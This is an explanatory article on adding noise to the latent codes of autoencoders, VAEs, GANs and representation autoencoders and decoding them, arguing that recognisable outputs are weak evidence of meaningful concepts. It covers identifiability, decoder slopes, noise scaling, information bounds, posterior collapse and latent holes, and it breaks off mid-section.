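# Adding noise to a learned representation and decoding it, as a test of whether its concepts are meaningful

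## What the test is and what it is supposed to show

Many neural networks turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and then compute with that list instead of the original. People can't tell what the list holds by looking at it, so one popular test is to turn it back into a picture or text, often after changing the numbers at random, and see whether the result still makes sense. The test is supposed to show whether the network has organised its numbers around meaningful concepts. Getting a face or a well-formed sentence from the altered list is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the part of the system that draws the picture has learned a lot about pictures in general and can fill in what the numbers leave out.

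### A network that compresses digits

The usual small example is MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. An autoencoder is a network with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder passes the 784 numbers through several layers and reduces them to a much shorter list, such as 30 numbers, called the image's code. The decoder turns the code back into a 784-pixel image. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the input, without using the digit labels. The network can only do well by exploiting regularities in the images, such as the continuity of strokes and the nearly always blank corners.

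Each code is a point in a 30-dimensional latent space, which contains every possible code, including those that no image produces. Training a plain autoencoder doesn't control how its codes are spread through this space, so a random point may be unlike any code the decoder has handled. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) addressed this by making the code random. The encoder of its variational autoencoder outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate, the code is drawn at random from the resulting distribution, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from that draw. Training also pulls these distributions towards a fixed one, the prior, which in the standard version is a bell curve around zero in every coordinate. After training, decoding a code drawn from the prior gives a new image. Because the decoder was trained on noisy codes, that training has to be considered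 when interpreting how well it handles noise added later.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have no encoder. A generator turns random codes into images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In this test, the generator serves as the decoder. It never receives a real image as input, so there is no original to compare its output with.

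### Three ways to disturb a code

The noise test in its plain form has four steps.

1. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a code $z$.
2. The experimenter draws a random number for each coordinate, collects them in a list $\varepsilon$, and forms the disturbed code $z' = z + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise.
3. The decoder turns $z'$ into an output.
4. A viewer judges whether the output is still recognisable.

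The result depends largely on the noise level $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is tiny compared with the usual distance between codes, the test amounts to an ordinary reconstruction. If it is very large, $z'$ is close to a random point and the original image has little effect on the output. A result is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports $\sigma$ relative to the spread of the codes.

A second procedure uses no input and instead decodes codes drawn from the prior. Papers on variational autoencoders routinely print such samples next to reconstructions. *Solving Inverse Problems by Joint Posterior Maximization with a VAE Prior* (2019), for example, shows 100 of each for a digit model with a 12-number code, to illustrate what it calls the model's subjective quality. *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022), a tutorial that uses a 20-number code, decodes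 30 draws and reports that their quality was highly variable, with specks of noise across the digits.

The remaining procedure moves through the latent space in small steps. The experimenter picks points on the line between two codes, $(1-t)z_1 + t z_2$ for $t$ from 0 to 1, and decodes each one. Another option is to vary a single code along one direction and hold the rest fixed. The resulting row of pictures is called a traversal, and people often use it to argue that one direction stands for one concept. If the code has only two numbers, the experimenter can decode a grid that covers most of the space, as *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) did for values between −2 and 2 in both coordinates.

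### From a sensible picture to a meaningful representation

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) made an early and unusually explicit version of this inference in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained a GAN on a little over three million photographs of bedrooms. Its generator turned a code of 100 numbers into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. They then drew nine random codes and moved from each to the next in small steps, and every image along the way plausibly looked like a bedroom. In one row, a giant window slowly appeared in a room that had none, and in another, what seemed to be a television turned into a window. They wrote that if moving between codes produces changes like these, such as objects appearing and disappearing, "we can reason that the model has learned relevant and interesting representations".

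They also used the walk to check whether a generator had memorized its training images, and this use is better supported than the first. A generator that simply stored and returned those images should jump abruptly from one to another, so smooth transitions are evidence against memorization. Good-looking samples alone can't rule it out. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) describes a model that is little more than a look-up table, with a narrow bell curve around each training image, and points out that it would generate great samples.

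The inference from "not memorised" to "relevant representations" is much harder to justify. One would expect a television to turn gradually into a window whether the code represents windows or bright rectangles on walls, so one can't tell from the pictures which it represents.

*Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues, 2012) conjectured that deeper layers of a well-trained network better separate the underlying factors that make images differ, and that realistic images fill the space of those layers more evenly than they fill pixel space. Averaging the pixels of a 3 and a 7 produces two overlaid digits, but if the conjecture holds, the average of their deep codes should decode to something that looks like a digit. The paper tested the conjecture partly by interpolating between samples in this way. On this view, a plausible midpoint is evidence that the network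 has straightened the curved region that images occupy in pixel space, though directions in the straightened space need not match anyone's concepts.

Later work repeated the walk and often drew the same conclusion. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) used it on digits and celebrity faces and claimed only that the generator was learning smooth transitions between images. Borji's review restated Radford and colleagues' inference almost word for word. The 2024 work with the two-number code made the strongest claim. In the caption over its reconstructions and samples from the prior, it credits the model with a decent *understanding* of the data.

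Researchers were looking at generated images to see what a network had learned before either kind of model existed. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained a layered network on MNIST images and their labels, and titled one section "Looking into the Mind of a Neural Network". To generate a digit, they fixed the label, let the top layers of the network update one another many times, and passed the result down to the pixels. In one experiment they started from an image with each pixel on or off at random and decoded the internal state every 20 rounds of updates, so each row of pictures shows the state developing under a fixed label. The starting image contained no information about any digit, so whatever looked like a 4 in the later pictures came from the label and from what the network had learned about 4s.

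In their account, a mental state is the state of a hypothetical outside world in which the internal representation would be an accurate perception, and the decoded image shows that world. They added that they did not intend "mind" as a metaphor. Their conclusion lists two advantages of generative models: generating from the model makes it easy to see what the network has learned, and generating images from the deep hidden layers makes it possible to interpret the representations there. The two claims need different evidence. A page of good digits supports the first, about the network as a whole, but gives much weaker support to a claim about what one particular pattern of numbers stands for. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, made only the more modest claim, calling sampling an excellent test of our ability to represent complicated probability distributions.

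### What "meaningful" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "the code is meaningful" can be shorthand for at least three separate claims.

The weakest claim is that the code contains the information, meaning that someone who had only the code could work out whether the image showed a 3 or an 8. The natural check, which doesn't need a decoder, is to train a simple classifier on codes and see how often it gets the digit right on new images.

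A stronger claim is that the codes are arranged so that nearby ones stand for similar things. Codes can contain all the information about the images without being arranged this way. For example, if an encoder compressed each image perfectly and then encrypted the result, a decoder with the key would reproduce every digit exactly, but slightly changing one number in a code would give an unrelated or meaningless output. Walks and interpolations mostly test arrangement, as does the arithmetic that Radford and colleagues did on faces. They averaged the codes of three smiling women, subtracted the average for neutral women and added the average for neutral men, and the generator produced a smiling man. The results were unstable when they used a single example of each. Researchers can also examine arrangement without decoding. The tutorial with the 20-number code projected the codes of all its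 test images onto a plane and coloured each point by its digit.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, so that its behaviour would change if the information were removed. Testing this requires intervening in the model, which Radford and colleagues did in addition to their bedroom walk. They drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 generated bedrooms, then fitted a simple classifier to predict, from the activity in one of the generator's later layers, whether a spot lay on a window. This tested whether the layer contained information about windows. They then generated new rooms with and without the 200 feature maps (the grids of activity that make up the layer) to which the classifier had given positive weight. Without those maps, the network mostly stopped drawing windows and drew other objects in their place. This is much stronger evidence than the walk that something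 inside the generator functions as a window concept. However, the experiment concerns a layer inside the generator and does not show how the 100 numbers of the code are organised.

Whether a decoded output shows that a model uses certain information depends on whether the decoder is part of the model. An autoencoder's decoder is, so the model uses any information that shapes the decoder's output, at least to produce that output. If someone builds a separate decoder for a network that does another job, a good output shows that the decoder can extract the information, but the network itself may never use it.

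### Recognisable and identifiable

Suppose an encoder receives a 3, an experimenter adds noise to its code, and the decoder returns a well-formed 8. A viewer can immediately tell that the output shows an 8, so it passes the usual form of the noise test. But if asked which digit the encoder received, the viewer would also say 8, which is wrong. The output is recognisable, meaning that a viewer can say what kind of thing it shows, but it is not identifiable, because the viewer cannot tell from it which input, or even which class of input, the encoder received.

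*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) mapped the whole latent space of a digit model with a two-number code and found boundaries where the output changes from one digit to another, or from thin strokes to thick ones. Noise that moves a code across one of these boundaries changes the digit or its stroke thickness, but the output still looks like a digit. Even codes far outside the region occupied by real images produce recognisable outputs. The paper treats this as exceptional robustness, in which the decoder pulls unexpected codes back to the kind of image it learned to produce. This is a fair description of a good decoder, but it makes the test less informative about the code, because codes that belong to no image in the data still decode to digits.

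The decoder fills in missing information using what it learned in training about how outputs usually look. Goodfellow gives an example from super-resolution, the task of turning a small, coarse image into a large, sharp one. Many sharp images fit the same coarse one, so the model has to add information that the input didn't contain, and a convincing eyelash in the result is not evidence that the coarse image recorded one.

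Viewers naming the input's class from the output is stronger evidence that information survived than viewers finding the output recognisable. With ten equally common digits, specifying the class takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. If viewers name the right input class for 90 percent of the outputs, then at least 2.5 of those bits survived the encoder, the noise and the decoder, by Fano's inequality, a standard bound that links error rates to information. Recognisability guarantees no surviving bits, even at 100 percent, because a decoder that ignored its code and produced clear digits at random would also get a perfect score. Decoders do sometimes ignore their codes, a failure that researchers call posterior collapse.

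An output can also fail the usual test even though the code carried information about the input. For example, a decoder might return a grey smear that no one would call a digit, while viewers who compare it with ten candidate images still pick the right one far more often than they would by chance.

A decoded image can also be identifiable to different degrees. Adding noise to the code for a 3 may produce a 3 in different handwriting, which preserves the class but loses the individual image. This result supports the claim that the code holds digit identity, but not that it holds slant or stroke width. If the class survives moderate noise for most inputs, that is also evidence about how the codes are arranged, since it means that codes close to that of a 3 mostly decode to 3s.

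Most established ways of judging generated images don't test whether an image matches its source. Borji describes an experiment in which volunteers saw pictures for between 50 milliseconds and 2 seconds and clicked to say whether each was real or generated. The best model's samples passed as real about 40 percent of the time, against more than 90 percent for actual photographs. The experiment carefully measured how real the pictures looked, but it could not test whether they matched a source, because the models had started from random codes rather than source images.

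## Why decoded outputs stay recognisable or break down

The result of a noise test depends heavily on how the decoder was trained and how many numbers each code contains. Many decoders receive noisy codes throughout training, so mild noise in a later test resembles what they were trained on. Others are trained only on clean codes, and a small disturbance can ruin their output even when the disturbed code still contains enough information to identify the input. Researchers can often work out which case applies, and roughly how much noise a code can tolerate, before decoding any images.

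### The variational autoencoder trains on noisy codes

For each training image $x$, Kingma and Welling adjust the encoder and decoder to increase

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder outputs for the image, $p(z)$ is the prior, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given the code $z$. The expression is a lower bound on the image's log-probability under the model, which is too hard to compute directly.

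The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. Each coordinate of a code is drawn as $z_j = \mu_j + s_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the encoder's mean and spread for coordinate $j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ is standard bell-curve noise. Drawing a code this way is the second step of the noise test, with the encoder setting the noise level. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough with batches of about 100 images.

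The decoder therefore receives a different code each time an image comes up in training, but the target output is always the same clean image. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* points out that the decoder learns to filter out the noise, so the codes around each encoded image all decode to nearly the same output. If an experimenter encodes a training image, adds noise of about the size $s_j$ and gets the image back, this confirms that training worked. The paper notes that plain autoencoders, which are trained without this noise, also filter it out to some extent.

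One can even write down what an ideal decoder would return. Suppose that every image has the same spread $s$, that training minimises squared pixel error, and that the network is flexible enough to find the best possible function. Its output for a code $z$ is then a weighted average of the training images,

$$D^*(z) = \sum_i w_i(z)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-\mu_i\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

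in which $\mu_i$ is the mean code of image $x_i$. If $z$ lies near the codes of several similar 3s, the output is their average, which may well look cleaner and more typical than the 3 that the experimenter encoded. Noise in the code doesn't show up as specks in the picture, because the decoder has only clean images to average. Far from all the codes, one image usually has nearly all the weight, so the ideal decoder returns a clean digit there too. A real network only approximates this function and needn't follow it outside the region where it trained, but the formula gives one reason why a digit can come out of a code that belongs to no digit.

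The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For bell curves it has the closed form

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \ln s_j^2\big).$$

Without this term, training could shrink every $s_j$ to zero and produce an ordinary autoencoder. For a coordinate with mean zero, the term adds about 0.3 units to the loss at $s_j = 0.5$ and about 1.8 at $s_j = 0.1$, so training makes a coordinate more precise only if this reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset the increase.

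As a result, the same test noise can be trivial for one coordinate and severe for another. Suppose an experimenter adds noise of 0.1 to a sampled code. A coordinate with $s_j = 0.5$ already had five times that much noise in training, so the total rises only to 0.51. For a coordinate with $s_j = 0.05$, the total more than doubles, to 0.11.

### Other decoders that train on noise

Denoising autoencoders, introduced by Vincent and colleagues in 2008, also learn from corrupted data, but the corruption is in the input. The training program damages an image, for instance by setting random pixels to zero, and the network has to output the original. This doesn't train the decoder as directly to tolerate noise in the code. Damaging the pixels shifts the code only in the directions in which the encoder responds to that damage, so the decoder learns to undo only those shifts. Noise added directly to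 the code shifts it in every direction, including many that didn't occur in training.

Some recent image generators have gone back to adding noise to the code. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze networks that others had trained to recognise what is in an image, such as DINOv2, and trained a decoder to rebuild the image from their output. They call the combination a representation autoencoder. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the code for a 256-by-256-pixel image is 256 lists of 768 numbers, and they rescale each list to mean zero and variance one.

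Zheng and colleagues wanted to generate new images with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step. Their model produced codes, which the decoder then turned into pixels. Generated codes are always slightly wrong, and a decoder that has seen only clean codes may handle them badly, so the researchers added noise to the codes while training the decoder. Each time, they set the noise strength to the absolute value of a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$. At their usual setting, $\tau = 0.8$, half of the strengths exceed 0.54, which is more than half the spread of the code itself.

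Zheng and colleagues scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs; lower is better. Adding noise during decoder training improved the score of generated images from 4.81 to 4.28 but worsened that of reconstructions from 0.49 to 0.57. Raising $\tau$ to 1.0 changed the scores slightly further, to 4.20 and 0.60. With another encoder, MAE, the score of generated images improved much more, from 16.14 to 8.38, and reconstructions again became slightly worse. They attribute the worse reconstructions to noise removing fine detail.

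This experiment matters for the noise test because its encoder was frozen. The codes were the same whether or not the decoder was trained with noise, so any difference in how much imperfect codes degrade the outputs comes from the decoder.

*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related model whose decoder was so sensitive that noise of 0.1 produced obvious artefacts in the picture. Training the decoder further on codes with noise of random strength up to 0.2 fixed this. The same codes could therefore fail the noise test before the extra training and pass it afterwards. If the test measured whether the codes stand for meaningful concepts, changing only the decoder should not have affected the result.

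Not every decoder of this kind is trained on noise. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried the technique in a larger system that generates images from written descriptions, using $\tau = 0.2$ because higher values made the decoder hard to train. It noticeably improved the generated images during about the first 15,000 training steps of the generator, but the benefit was negligible by 120,000 steps, and they left the technique out of their later experiments. Their finding concerns the quality of generated images, so it doesn't show whether a decoder trained on clean codes tolerates added noise as well as one trained on noise.

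Diffusion models are the extreme case of training on noise. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual method, which mixes the data $x$ with noise $\varepsilon$ as $(1-t)x + t\varepsilon$ and trains the network at every $t$ from 0 to 1. A well-trained diffusion model produces recognisable outputs at any noise level. Even at $t = 1$ it turns the noise into a convincing image, but that image cannot be identifiable, because nothing of the original remains in the noise.

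### How far a small disturbance moves the output

For small noise there is a simple formula for the change in the output. Near a given code, one can approximate the decoder $D$ by a straight-line function:

$$D(z+\sigma\varepsilon) \approx D(z) + \sigma J\varepsilon.$$

$J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, a table of slopes. For a digit of 784 pixels and a code of 30 numbers it has 784 rows and 30 columns, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which pixel $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ increases. The random numbers in $\varepsilon$ are independent with variance one, so when one squares the change and averages over the noise, the cross terms vanish and only the squared slopes remain:

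$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\sigma J\varepsilon\|^2 = \sigma^2\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2 = \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, $\|J\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The expected squared change in the output is therefore the square of the noise level times $\|J\|_F^2$. For a given noise level, this depends only on the decoder's slopes around that code, so a small change may mean only that the decoder is flat there.

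The sum also doesn't show how the slopes are spread across the coordinates. For a 30-number code, one decoder could have every coordinate change the picture at a rate of 1, while another could have one coordinate change it at a rate of about 5.5 and the other 29 have no effect. The squared slopes sum to 30 for both, so random noise changes their outputs by the same amount on average.

Squared pixel change is also a poor measure of changes in meaning. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel may change more pixels than closing the gaps in a 3 to make it an 8. The formula fails near a boundary where the output switches from one digit to another, because the slopes change quickly there.

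The same expansion shows what training on noise does to a decoder. If the target is the clean image $x$, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(z+\sigma\varepsilon)-x\|^2 \approx \|D(z)-x\|^2 + \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 + \sigma^2\,(D(z)-x)\cdot\sum_j\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial z_j^2}.$$

Once the decoder reconstructs well, $D(z)-x$ is small and so is the last term, leaving the ordinary reconstruction error plus a penalty on steep slopes in the decoder. Liu and colleagues justify their repair in the same way, as an implicit penalty on how strongly the decoder amplifies small changes. The penalty makes the decoder flatter around the training codes, and this flatness improves its results on a noise test.

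Liu and colleagues trace the artefacts to noise that moves codes away from those of real images. Researchers usually assume that codes of real images lie on a thin curved sheet inside the latent space. Training a decoder only on that sheet doesn't limit how strongly its output changes in directions that lead off it, and random noise in a high-dimensional space points mostly in those directions. To test this idea on a toy model, they placed two-dimensional data on a flat plane inside a larger space, trained a small diffusion model to generate points there, and decoded the points with a decoder whose off-plane response they could set. Adding dimensions made little difference when they set that response to zero, but with a strong response the generated shape broke down in 128 dimensions.

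They attribute this to the larger number of off-plane directions in which errors can build up. But in their toy decoder the off-plane weights shrink as the space grows, so by the slope formula the expected value of $\|J\|_F^2$ near the plane is the same in small and large spaces. Random noise of a fixed level should therefore do the same damage in both. The extra damage would then have to come from the diffusion model, whose points missed the plane by more per coordinate in the larger spaces. The experiment supports the claim that off-plane slopes are harmful, but it is weaker evidence that a high-dimensional code must be fragile under a noise test.

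### A noise level needs a unit

An autoencoder that fails the noise test can pass it after its codes are rescaled, although it still represents every image in the same way. Suppose we multiply the weights and biases of the encoder's last layer by 10 and divide the weights that the decoder applies to the code by 10. Every code becomes ten times larger, but the two changes cancel, so the outputs without noise do not change. Noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ now has only the effect that 0.05 had in the original model.

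A bare value of $\sigma$ therefore means nothing without a unit, and the natural unit is the spread of the codes. *RAC* (2026), which compares two image decoders under noise, disturbs each code as

$$z_\sigma = z + \sigma\,\mathrm{std}(z)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{std}(z)$ is the standard deviation of that model's own undisturbed codes. Multiplying the codes by 10 now multiplies the noise by 10 as well, and the result of the test stays the same. The variational autoencoder has a unit built in, because its second term pulls the codes towards a prior with spread one. Zheng and colleagues get theirs by rescaling each list of numbers before the decoder receives it.

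A single standard deviation for the whole code doesn't solve the problem completely. One could multiply only the first coordinate by 10 and compensate in the decoder, and the outputs would again be unchanged. The overall standard deviation would rise, so the other coordinates would receive more noise than before. Measuring the spread of each coordinate separately takes care of this, but not of changes that mix coordinates with one another, such as a rotation after stretching. To be safe against every linear change, the experimenter has to give the noise the same pattern of variances and correlations as the codes:

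$$z' = z + \sigma\,\Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon,$$

with $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the codes. This version has a drawback in a network whose codes lie close to a sheet, because the noise then hardly ever leaves the main directions of the data and may miss the steep off-sheet slopes. Which noise to use depends on whether the experimenter wants to know about typical variation in the data or about arbitrary errors in the code.

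The scale of the codes also matters in training. If the encoder and decoder were trained together with fixed noise of 0.5 in the code, and nothing limited the size of the codes, training could make the noise harmless by making the codes very large. The KL term prevents this by penalising large means. In a representation autoencoder, the frozen encoder and the rescaling prevent it.

### How many bits can survive

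A code that tolerates strong noise can't also hold a lot of detail in few numbers. The standard result for a noisy channel, due to Claude Shannon, makes this exact. If a coordinate has variance one and the experimenter adds independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the disturbed coordinate contains at most

$$I = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

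of information about the original. It reaches this limit if the coordinate itself follows a bell curve. For several coordinates the limits add up, and correlations between coordinates only lower the total.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Bits per coordinate | 2 coordinates | 30 coordinates | 512 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 6.7 | 100 | 1,700 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 35 | 594 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 15 | 256 |
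| 2 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 82 |

No decoder can get round these limits, however good its pictures are.

With a two-number code and noise of $\sigma = 1$, at most one of the 3.3 bits needed to name a digit survives. By Fano's inequality, viewers who try to name the encoded digit will be wrong at least 42 percent of the time, even if the decoder always produces a sharp digit.

With 512 coordinates, noise at $\sigma = 1$ leaves room for 256 bits. Picking out one of MNIST's 60,000 training images takes only 15.9 bits, so it is no surprise that the class, or even the individual image, survives if the coordinates are reasonably independent. Long codes are likely to do well on this test, so their success is weaker evidence that their concepts are meaningful.

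A code can also survive noise because it contains very little information. For example, an encoder might record a single bit, whether a photograph shows an indoor or an outdoor scene, by writing $+1$ or $-1$ into all 512 coordinates. With noise of $\sigma = 5$, five times the code's own spread, a decoder can still average the coordinates and get the right answer all but a few times in a million. If it then draws a typical room or landscape, the outputs will look excellent at a noise level that would destroy a detailed code.

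In the variational autoencoder the KL term puts a price on each bit. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes the term as a limit on the information that passes through the code, and rewrites it using the aggregate posterior $q(z)$, the distribution one gets by pooling the codes of all training images. Averaged over those images, the term splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

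The first part of the penalty is the information that codes contain about images, and the second is the mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior. If a coordinate has training noise of 0.1 and its pooled codes match the prior, it carries 3.3 bits of information and adds exactly 3.3 bits to the penalty. Training therefore removes information from the code unless the decoder needs it, and in some models it removes nearly all the information.

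### Coordinates that the decoder ignores

A coordinate's KL penalty is zero only when the encoder outputs mean 0 and spread 1 for every image. The coordinate is then pure noise, and the best decoder gives it no influence on the output. Its column in the decoder's Jacobian is zero, so adding noise of any size to it doesn't change a pixel. This is called posterior collapse, and it can affect a few coordinates or the whole code.

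*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman et al., 2016) reports this problem with text. The decoder was a recurrent network that predicted each word from the earlier words and the code. In training, the earlier words were enough for good predictions, while any use of the code increased the KL term. The KL term usually fell to almost zero, and the decoder became an ordinary language model that produced fluent sentences unrelated to the input. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by gradually increasing the weight of the KL term from zero and by randomly hiding earlier words from the decoder, which made the code more useful.

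In a collapsed text model, noise added to the code can't damage the grammar, because the decoder produces it without using the code. Every noisy code decodes to a well-formed sentence, but a reader could do no better than chance at guessing which sentence the encoder received.

Collapse also happens in image models, usually in only some coordinates. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) plotted the first ten coordinates of several models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Most of the ten had collapsed in the standard variational autoencoder and in a variant called $\beta$-TCVAE. If 450 of 512 coordinates have collapsed, only the noise added to the other 62 affects the decoded image, so the total distance that the noise moved the code would greatly exaggerate the disturbance.

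*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* describes a method for finding such coordinates. One draws a code from the prior and copies it, giving a single coordinate a new random value. One then decodes both codes, encodes the outputs again, and compares that coordinate in the two new codes. The scaled difference is near 1 when the encoder fully recovers the new value and near 0 when the change has no effect that the encoder can detect. An experimenter can run this check first to learn which coordinates noise can affect.

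### Distances in 512 dimensions

Two-dimensional plots give misleading intuitions about codes with many coordinates. If each of 512 coordinates is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared length of the code is 512, so a typical length is $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all codes drawn from the prior therefore lie in a thin shell about 22.6 from the centre. The prior is densest at the centre, but the region around it is so small compared with the shell that random draws practically never fall there.

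Each coordinate of the midpoint between two independent codes is the average of two independent numbers and has variance one half. The midpoint's typical length is therefore $\sqrt{256} = 16$, more than nine standard deviations below the usual length. A decoder trained on codes in the shell has had almost no training on codes this short, which could explain a blurred or odd picture halfway along an interpolation. Multiplying the midpoint by $\sqrt2$ restores the usual length, so if the picture then becomes normal, the length was the problem.

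Added noise makes codes too long. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it moves a code by about 11.3, half of the code's length. Random directions in a large space are almost at right angles to the code, so the disturbed code has length $\sqrt{512 \times 1.25} \approx 25.3$, which puts it nearly four standard deviations outside the shell. Dividing the disturbed code by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, here about 1.12, corrects the length and so separates the effect of a wrong length from the effect of the noise itself.

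A shift of 11.3 is about a third of the typical distance between two independent codes, which is 32. More importantly, the noise does not favour the direction of any other code. To end up closer to a particular neighbour than to its original position, a code would have to move 16 units towards that neighbour, and the noise typically moves it only about 0.5 units in any one direction. Even noise of $\sigma = 2$, which moves a code by 45, further than the distance to its neighbours, would almost certainly leave it closer to its original position than to any of 60,000 other random codes.

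With a long code, identifying the input after noise shows that the information survived, but not necessarily that similar inputs have similar codes. Suppose a system assigns a random list of 512 numbers to each training image and decodes by looking up the nearest list. Two photographs of the same cat would have codes as far apart as those of a cat and a lorry. Yet with noise of $\sigma = 1$ or even 2, the system would return the right training image almost every time, so its outputs would be both recognisable and identifiable. Codes from trained encoders aren't random, and those of similar images may be much closer together than 32, the typical distance between random codes, so one has to compare the noise with measured distances between codes.

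### Holes and broken outputs

A decoder can only be expected to work in the region where it was trained, which seldom matches the prior exactly. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the usual mismatch, in which some regions have high probability under the prior but low probability under the pooled codes of real images. Codes drawn from the prior will regularly land in these regions, where the decoder has had little training. *D2C* (2021) defines an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-prior hole as a set of codes with probability at least $\delta$ under the prior and at most $\epsilon$ under the pooled codes, with $\delta$ larger than $\epsilon$. If $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, at least one sample in five comes from a region that supplied at most one training code in a hundred.

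One way to avoid the problem is to sample from the pooled codes instead of the prior. According to *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, their distribution usually takes too much computation to calculate, because it involves every image in the dataset. Encoding a random training image still gives a sample from it, but the decoder then mostly reconstructs training images.

*Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) cites reports that samples from holes decode into obscure, corrupted images or sentences with faulty syntax and strange meanings. Unfamiliar inputs can land in a hole even without added noise. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) trained a variational autoencoder only on 0s and 1s, with codes on the surface of a sphere, and then gave it 9s. The encoder put many of the 9s in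 the region that the training digits had left empty.

The word "hole" also has a second meaning, and the evidence depends on which one a paper uses. *Vacant Holes* gives both. A hole can be a region where the prior and the pooled codes disagree because of where the encoder puts the data, or a place where two neighbouring codes decode to very different outputs because of a sudden jump in the decoder. *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) searched for these jumps using four large text datasets. It found them densely packed everywhere, not only where there were no training codes, and models with more of them produced worse text. The 2022 paper on density gaps found no hole problem in standard text models, but it was looking for the first kind of hole, a mismatch with the prior.

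Posterior collapse explains that last result. If the encoder outputs the prior for every sentence, the pooled codes match the prior exactly, so holes of the first kind cannot occur. The density-gap paper found that holes appeared when researchers applied existing remedies for collapse, which make the codes carry information again. A model can therefore start to produce some broken sentences because its codes have become more informative, and a test based only on recognisable output would rank it below a model that ignores its input.

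A broken output therefore has at least two possible causes: the noise may have destroyed the information, or it may have moved the code to a region the decoder wasn't trained on. The channel formula helps to tell these apart because it gives the information loss independently of the decoder. In a code of 512 independent coordinates that follow bell curves, noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ leaves up to 1,700 bits, whether the decoder returns a clean picture or coloured static. A simple classifier trained on the noisy codes can show whether the information that identifies the digit has survived. If the classifier reliably names the right digit while the decoder produces static, the fault lies in the decoder.

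## Experiments that add noise to image, sentence and prompt codes

Experimenters can also look for such faults without labels by encoding the decoder's output again and comparing the new code with the old one. This is one of several ways to quantify the results of the noise test, and the measurements often support a narrower claim than the decoded pictures and sentences suggest.

### Decoding a code and encoding the output

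*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* calls the round trip the latent response function,

$$h(z) = f(D(z)),$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $f$ gives the encoder's mean code for an image. The paper treats every code as a sum $z = s + u$. The part $s$ is the mean code of some image $x$, and $u$ is noise of the kind that a variational autoencoder adds in training. A decoder that filters out this noise draws the same image from $s+u$ as from $s$, so encoding the image gives back $s$. For small noise and a nearly correct reconstruction, the response is approximately

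$$h(s+u) \approx s + J_f\,(D(s)-x) + J_f J_D\,u,$$

with $J_f$ and $J_D$ the tables of slopes of the encoder and the decoder. The middle term comes from errors in the reconstruction, which shift the new code a little. The last term is the noise that gets through the decoder, and it vanishes where the decoder is flat. The round trip therefore removes noise without anyone having to know what the code represents.

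This makes it possible to separate the coordinates that carry information from those that carry only noise. The check for collapsed coordinates, which changes one coordinate and looks for the change after the round trip, extends to a full table with the entries

$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|h_k(z^{(j)}) - h_k(z)\big|^2.$$

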